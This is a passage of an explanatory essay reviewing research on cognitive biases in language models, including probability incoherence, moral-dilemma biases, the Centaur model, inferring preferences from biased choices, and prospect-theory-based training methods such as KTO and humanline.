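The score detects incoherence, so a model could greatly overestimate the chance of success and still score zero, as long as its two answers added up to 100%. GPT-5.4-mini gave success an average probability of about 57% and failure about 56%, which adds up to about 113%. Fourteen of the models gave totals above 100% on average, which is an error whatever the true probabilities were.

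In the comparison of 11 models before and after post-training, the average total fell in all five Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four Llama models, by 15 to 41. It also rose in a Gemma model and fell slightly in a Mistral one. It ended closer to 100% in five of the 11 models and further away in six. Before post-training, some models gave many unusable answers, including nearly nine in ten from the Mistral model. If post-training simply passed on one shared human bias, we would expect the totals to shift in the same direction. The opposite shifts suggest that details of each company's method matter a good deal.

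Across 17 models and six languages, scores varied almost five times as much between models as between languages. If the incoherence came from habits of expression in a particular language, we would expect scores to differ more between languages.

The same study found that avoiding the conjunction fallacy doesn't make a model coherent in general. In another test, the evidence for or against an outcome grew stronger over four steps, so the model's probability estimate should have moved steadily in one direction. The five models that rarely broke the conjunction rule failed this test 27% to 47% of the time.

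### Beliefs and preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked older models questions about beliefs, which have a correct answer in logic or probability, and about preferences, which concern what to choose. The more advanced of these models gave more rational answers about beliefs but more human-like answers about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2.

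In one preference question, people receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In a second version, they receive $2,000 and choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both are choices between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and the gamble in the second.

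Bini and colleagues conjecture that more data and computation help models answer questions about beliefs correctly, while training on human feedback makes their choices more like people's. This is plausible, because a model can learn from data how coins behave but not how much risk someone should accept. The comparison between models doesn't test the conjecture, because newer and larger models differ from the others in several ways at once. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who maximises expected utility made its answers about both beliefs and choices more rational, so the models could at least partly follow the rational standard when asked.

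### A bias that people did not show

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on moral dilemmas. The models showed a stronger preference for inaction (omission bias) than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a dilemma in which a roommate has a serious problem during an important call. A typical model says no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

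These answers conflict whether or not one accepts a particular moral theory. The "no" bias is also hard to explain as copying from humans, because the people in the study didn't show it. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) describes how the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source of the bias. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The version with only pretraining did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Centaur is the better comparison, because a model with only pretraining might show no bias just because its answers are erratic.

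Omission bias is easier to defend. Some people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it, and an adviser who knows little about a situation has some reason to avoid recommending drastic action. But the models favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so such rules can't fully explain the bias.

### Models that exaggerate human biases

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that models reproduce and exaggerate human biases. They cite work in which several models were more likely to convict a speaker of African American English than a speaker of standard American English who said the same thing. They also cite biases that training text is unlikely to explain, such as a preference for text written by other language models. People can also pick up biases from models. In hiring experiments,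 participants who worked with a moderately biased system followed its racial preferences almost exactly.

A model would exaggerate some human habits even if it had learned them perfectly. If 60% of people choose one answer and the model always gives the most likely answer, it will give that answer every time. This still matters to users, because advisers who disagree may catch each other's mistakes, while a single model can repeat the same mistake across a million conversations.

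Marin-Llobet and colleagues want independent auditors to measure biases in a standard way and publish the results in a register. Minimum standards would tighten over time, and regulators could keep badly biased models out of high-stakes uses. The researchers also propose a tax that rises with a model's bias and usage, and want developers to share legal liability with the organisations using their models.

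Most of the evidence cited by proponents of a tax on model bias concerns social bias. People who defend some biases as rational don't need to excuse a model that convicts people because of their dialect. Taxing cognitive biases would require an agreed list of errors. If that list counted using a person's work clothes to guess their job as an error, developers would pay more tax on a model that used evidence well. The proponents' claim that many biases grow stronger with each generation also doesn't hold for everything they call cognitive bias, since Bini and colleagues found that better models made fewer errors about beliefs.

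Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, make a similar distinction. They see broad agreement that developers should reduce social stereotypes, but think nobody has properly discussed whether they should also reduce cognitive biases. Correcting a bias requires choosing a replacement. Neither a self-driving car that stays on course and hits three people nor one trained to turn and hit one person is neutral. This is a good objection to treating omission bias as a purely technical fault to repair. The objection is weaker for the "no" bias, because a developer can require consistent answers without deciding which action is right.

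### Where in training to intervene

Knowing where a pattern came from isn't enough to tell whether it is an error. Models learned correct arithmetic from people too, and post-training can introduce good habits as well as bad ones. But once a developer has decided that a pattern is an error, knowing its origin helps them work out how to correct it.

If a model learned the error in pretraining, ordinary instruction data may not remove it. Itzhak and colleagues suggest finding and excluding harmful examples from the pretraining text, or penalising biased answers during pretraining. Removing human mistakes from the text could make a model worse at understanding the people who make them. Itzhak and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that this is necessary, because the instruction data they swapped was not designed to correct biases. Qiu and colleagues had more success with targeted training.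 They taught small models to learn from users' choices of flights, and the skill carried over to other kinds of shopping.

Developers may not need to train away a habit that people and models share because it usually works. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which telling models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing almost eliminated their bias towards relative value. When an instruction works that well, developers can add it where absolute payoffs matter and leave the habit alone elsewhere.

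An error that first appears in post-training is best corrected there. Maier, one of the researchers behind the moral dilemmas, told Dolan that asking people to rate a chatbot's answers isn't enough to detect such problems. A rater who sees only one version of the roommate question may find "no" sensible. Training could instead use both versions and reward the model for recommending the same action in both. A model could earn that reward by always recommending inaction, so the developer would still have to decide what to do about omission bias.

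Developers can find out which case they face by giving a model the same test after each stage of training. Outside researchers usually can't, so Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask companies to share copies of their models from successive stages. The test should include questions with undisputed answers, so that nobody mistakes an early version's random answers for a lack of bias.

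## Learning from human judgments

Developers also deliberately train models on human choices and ratings. Whether that data should include human biases depends on what the model is for. Suppose a shopper pays $30 for a warranty on a $1,000 phone that has a 1% chance of breaking, so the warranty will pay her $10 on average. A retailer forecasting sales wants a model that predicts she will buy it. An AI shopping assistant has to work out what she wants, which might be peace of mind. An AI financial adviser has to judge whether the warranty is worth its price. If she bought it because she overestimated the risk, the retailer's model should reproduce her mistake, the assistant should recognize it, and the adviser should avoid it.

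### Predicting choices with Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers wrote out the records of 160 experiments as text, covering 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict only the people's responses, not the instructions. In one experiment, people choose between an 80% chance of 4 points and a certain 3 points. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, but if a person took the certain 3 points, Centaur is trained to predict that choice.

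They held out a tenth of the participants for testing. The table shows the probability each model typically gave to the choice a person made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |

(These are geometric means, calculated from the published log-likelihoods.)

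Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. In four economic games, it correctly predicted people's moves 64% of the time but an artificial agent's moves only 35% of the time. People in the original study had the same difficulty with the agent, and because Centaur is meant to model people, sharing that difficulty counts in its favor.

Good predictions don't show that Centaur understands the experiments. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested it on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer J every time, and Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four. On two of the tasks, it did so even when the text contained only key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their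 answers.

The order to answer J is a weaker test than it seems, because the transcripts still showed people pressing other keys, and a good model would predict that they would keep doing so. Centaur also predicted better with the real instructions, so it made some use of them. But a researcher who wants to know how people would respond to a new instruction can't rely on a model that mostly continues the pattern of earlier answers.

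Centaur also lacks some basic human limits. Critics found that it recalled too many digits and reacted too fast for a human (O'Grady, 2025). In tests by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven, and it could be prompted to give a reaction time of one millisecond (quoted in ArnoldIT, *the human mind in software it is alive*, 2025).

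*Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. This objection may not matter to a retailer who only needs predictions, but it matters for the dispute about rationality. Centaur can predict that people will take the 3 points without showing whether they are being reasonably cautious or misjudging an 80% chance.

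### Simulated participants who reason too well

Researchers also use ordinary chat models as simulated participants, and training that makes a model more coherent can make it worse at simulating people. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a task that 553 Americans had done shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had judged 78 probabilities, such as the chance that Biden would win Ohio, or both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 did the task once for each person, with a prompt that gave the person's age, gender, education and home state and asked for first impressions.

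| Error | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating "A and B" above A or above B (conjunction fallacy) | 58.5% of judgments | 18.8% |
| Rating "A or B" below A or below B | 57.5% of judgments | 18.7% |
| Average distance from 100% when the two candidates' chances in a state are added up | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |

Suppose the designer of a forecasting website uses GPT-5 to test whether visitors need a warning when their answers don't add up to 100%. The tests would suggest that the warning is unnecessary, but people in this study were off by 25 points on average.

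The personal profiles also had little effect on GPT-5's error rates. In that respect, its 553 simulated people were more like one person answering 553 times, and a researcher who treated them as a sample of Americans could badly underestimate how much people differ. When Imannezhad and colleagues asked GPT-5 about the 2028 election, with unnamed candidates, the two kinds of error were even rarer, at 12.9% and 14.7%, so knowing who won in 2020 doesn't explain its coherence.

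Some of the human errors may be random. Suppose someone's credence is 50% that Biden will win Michigan and 45% that he will win both Michigan and Ohio. If each rating they give contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, they will rate the combination as more likely than Michigan alone about 36% of the time, even though their underlying credences are coherent. If random error were the whole explanation, however, people with noisier answers would probably make more errors of both kinds, but the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.03). A simulated participant has to reproduce the errors whatever their cause.

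*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that models could reproduce human biases accurately when told to act like humans. However, they mostly failed to reproduce how mental load and bias interact in people.

Models also expect people to be more rational than people really are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Ryan Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the higher average payoff. For people's real choices, the correlation was 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were closer to what people chose.

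Avoiding risk can be reasonable, so it is debatable whether these predictions were "more rational", but they were wrong about people whichever norm of rationality is right.

Newer tests have found much the same. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models maximised expected gains unless the instructions said otherwise. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that simulated participants in business experiments reproduced the effects seen in people but were more rational on average. One exception was a forecasting task in which all the models reacted less to new data than people did. This put them closer to the ideal than people when demand was stable, because people overreacted, but further from it when demand was shifting, because people already reacted too little.

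### From a choice to a preference

To work out what someone wants from what they choose, an assistant has to assume something about how they choose. A common assumption is that people usually pick what they value most but sometimes slip:

P(choose option j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

U is the value of an option to the chooser, and the sum runs over all the options. The shopper buys the warranty 73% of the time if it is worth one unit more to her than going without, and 27% of the time if it is worth one unit less. If an assistant initially assigns equal probability to the two cases, Bayes' rule raises its probability that she values warranties to 73% after one purchase and 95% after three.

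This rule allows for random slips but not for a bias that pushes every choice the same way. Suppose the shopper would pay up to $40 for the warranty. If she judges the 1% risk correctly, $10 of that covers her expected loss, and the other $30 is what peace of mind is worth to her. But people often give small probabilities too much weight. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, a probability p counts as:

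w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, a shopper weighs probabilities at their actual values. If it is 0.69, she treats a 1% risk as if it were 4%, and will also pay $40 even if she cares nothing for peace of mind. An assistant that assumes she is rational will keep buying her warranties at that price, while one that accounts for her bias will decline them, saving her $30 each time on average.

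Observing more choices can help separate these explanations. At a 3% risk, the shopper who values peace of mind at $30 would pay up to $60, while the one with the distorted sense of probability would pay up to $81.

People and models both tend to interpret other people's choices as rational. Ryan Liu and colleagues had models rank 47 choices, such as taking one sweet over two others, by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with the ranking from a rational analysis. A model can therefore interpret choices much as people do and still be wrong when the chooser is biased.

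Models can also infer a preference from a choice that reveals none. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That shows only that people like more money, but the models then favoured Tenits in their own choices.

### Why watching people is not enough

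Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who sees only a person's actions can't learn both what the person wants and how they go wrong, no matter how many actions the observer sees. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the observed actions.

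The shopper might want exactly what she does and choose perfectly. She might want the opposite and always choose the worst option. Or she might want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three accounts fit everything she does or ever would do, so further observation can't rule any of them out.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here, because each of these absurd accounts needs little more than a list of her actions. A realistic account of her wants and biases is probably longer. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the realistic account also gives a rival account that is about as simple but has the opposite goals. This part of their argument is not a full proof, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the language it is written in.

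An assistant therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and it can't get them from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions all the time. They don't suppose, for example, that the shopper wants to get rid of her money but is bad at it. Asking her what she wants helps only if the assistant assumes that she knows and answers honestly, because her answer is also behaviour.

Resource rationality could supply some of these assumptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They add that the approach wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

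The dispute about human rationality matters more here than it did for calibration, because an assistant's answer about what the shopper wants depends on whether it treats her choice as a mistake.

An assistant that wrongly judged her irrational would work against her. Suppose she often drops her phone, so her own risk of breaking it is 4%. The warranty is worth $40 to her on average, and an assistant that corrects her supposed bias takes away cover she was right to buy. If she keeps buying warranties, the assistant may count each purchase as further evidence of the bias. An assistant might also put a cautious person's savings at risk if it accepted the benchmark answer that preferring a certain 100 coins to a gamble is a bias.

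Assuming that people are more rational than they are is also harmful. An assistant that assumed every choice reflects what a person wants would conclude that a smoker who keeps failing to quit simply wants to smoke.

### When a known bias reveals more

An AI system can learn more about what a person wants from biased choices than from rational ones, if it knows which bias the person has. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found this in all three of their simulated environments, for some types and amounts of irrationality. One of their examples is short-sightedness, which can make a person's behaviour depend on rewards that a rational person would ignore.

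Suppose a walker can turn left, towards a café worth 2 units and then a park worth 10, or right, towards a bakery worth either 1 or 3. A rational walker turns left in both cases, so an observer learns nothing about the bakery's value from the choice. A walker who considers only the next stop turns right if the bakery is worth 3 and left if it is worth 1, so the observer can work out its value from one choice. If the observer wrongly thinks this walker is rational, however, a right turn will suggest that the bakery is worth more than 12.

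Removing biased choices from the data, or correcting them before training, would destroy this information. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to learn how a person is irrational, but think it is probably easier than making the person rational.

### What ratings teach an assistant

In post-training, raters typically compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train the assistant on these picks, either directly or through a reward model. Either way, the picks serve as evidence of which answer is better for the user, so raters' errors affect the assistant. Faults in the reward model, such as a preference for confident wording, also affect the assistant.

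Suppose a user asks whether to buy a $30 phone warranty, and raters compare two answers. The first is that the warranty costs three times its average payout, and the second is mostly about the price of a new phone. Raters who weigh a 1% risk as if it were 4% may prefer the second. An assistant trained on many such choices would learn to recommend overpriced warranties. The raters also don't know whether the user tends to drop her phone or could afford to replace it.

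Ryan Liu and colleagues propose training one model to match what people expect and another to match how people behave. They think a model of human behaviour should keep habits such as accepting lower quality to save effort, while an assistant should drop them. They suggest that ratings may be better for teaching a model what people expect, and human-written answers for teaching it how people behave, but they did not test this.

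### Building prospect theory into training

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds an account of human values into the training objective. It needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, not a comparison between two. It uses the part of prospect theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for a gain, and −λ(z₀ − z)^α for a loss

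Here z is the outcome and z₀ is the reference point. When λ is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains, and when α is below 1, each further unit of gain or loss matters less. A gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 pays $60 on average, but if α is 1 and λ is 2, it feels worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200, or $40.

In KTO the outcome is a change in the model instead of a sum of money:

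z = log(probability of the answer under the model in training / its probability under a reference model)

If the model in training is twice as likely as the reference model to write a given answer, z is 0.69. Training is meant to push z above the reference point for good answers and below it for bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that other common training methods imply a similar account of human values.

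KTO left out the other part of prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added it in *Humanline* to explain why online training, in which the model keeps writing new answers for scoring, usually works better than offline training on a fixed set of answers. They argue that people judge a model by their perception of what it is likely to write, and that newly written answers match this perception better than old ones.

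Their method, also called humanline, makes two changes to training. Every few steps, it replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model being trained. It also limits the ratio of the trained model's probability for each token to the reference model's. In most of their tests, the limits were 0.22 and 4.48. If the trained model gives a token a 50% chance and the reference model gives it 10%, the ratio is 5, so the method reduces it to 4.48 and the token stops affecting that training step.

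Sijia Liu and colleagues tested this on instruction-following with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Online training produced 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of offline training against a stronger model, and humanline matched online training using the offline data. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports win rates of just over 15% for ordinary offline training and roughly 25% with humanline. With one training method, humanline was over six times faster than online training. On maths problems, a smaller model reached 59.3% accuracy with both online training and humanline, but with humanline it needed to produce new answers only a 64th as often.

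Ethayarajh told Chicago Booth that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, used a combination of online and humanline training.

### Serving users or winning ratings

The results show that humanline can make training cheaper, but not that it works by matching human perception. Sijia Liu and colleagues assumed that people misjudge the probabilities of a model's answers in the same way they misjudge the probabilities of winning money, and did not measure anyone's perception. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, although matching online training also required the limits on the ratio.

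The maths result also fits their explanation poorly, because whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on how people perceive it. They suggest that human perception may still matter because the model reasons in language. A simpler explanation is that training works better when it compares the model with a recent version of itself rather than an outdated one.

The experiments don't show whether users were better off either. In the instruction-following tests, a reward model scored the answers used in training, and GPT-4.1 judged the final answers. A better test would have people use the assistants for real decisions, rate the advice immediately and report later how those decisions turned out. This would show whether humanline improves outcomes or only ratings.

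Humanline is less likely to pass on human misjudgements of risk than its description suggests. It changes how much each piece of text counts in training, not the probabilities of the events that the text describes. The method itself would not teach a model to tell the shopper that her phone has a 4% chance of breaking. A model could learn to say that from raters who preferred exaggerated warnings, but this could happen without humanline too.

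Developers could reduce that danger by telling raters the true risk, the price and the user's circumstances. If raters still favoured the warranty, their choice would be better evidence that people value the peace of mind.
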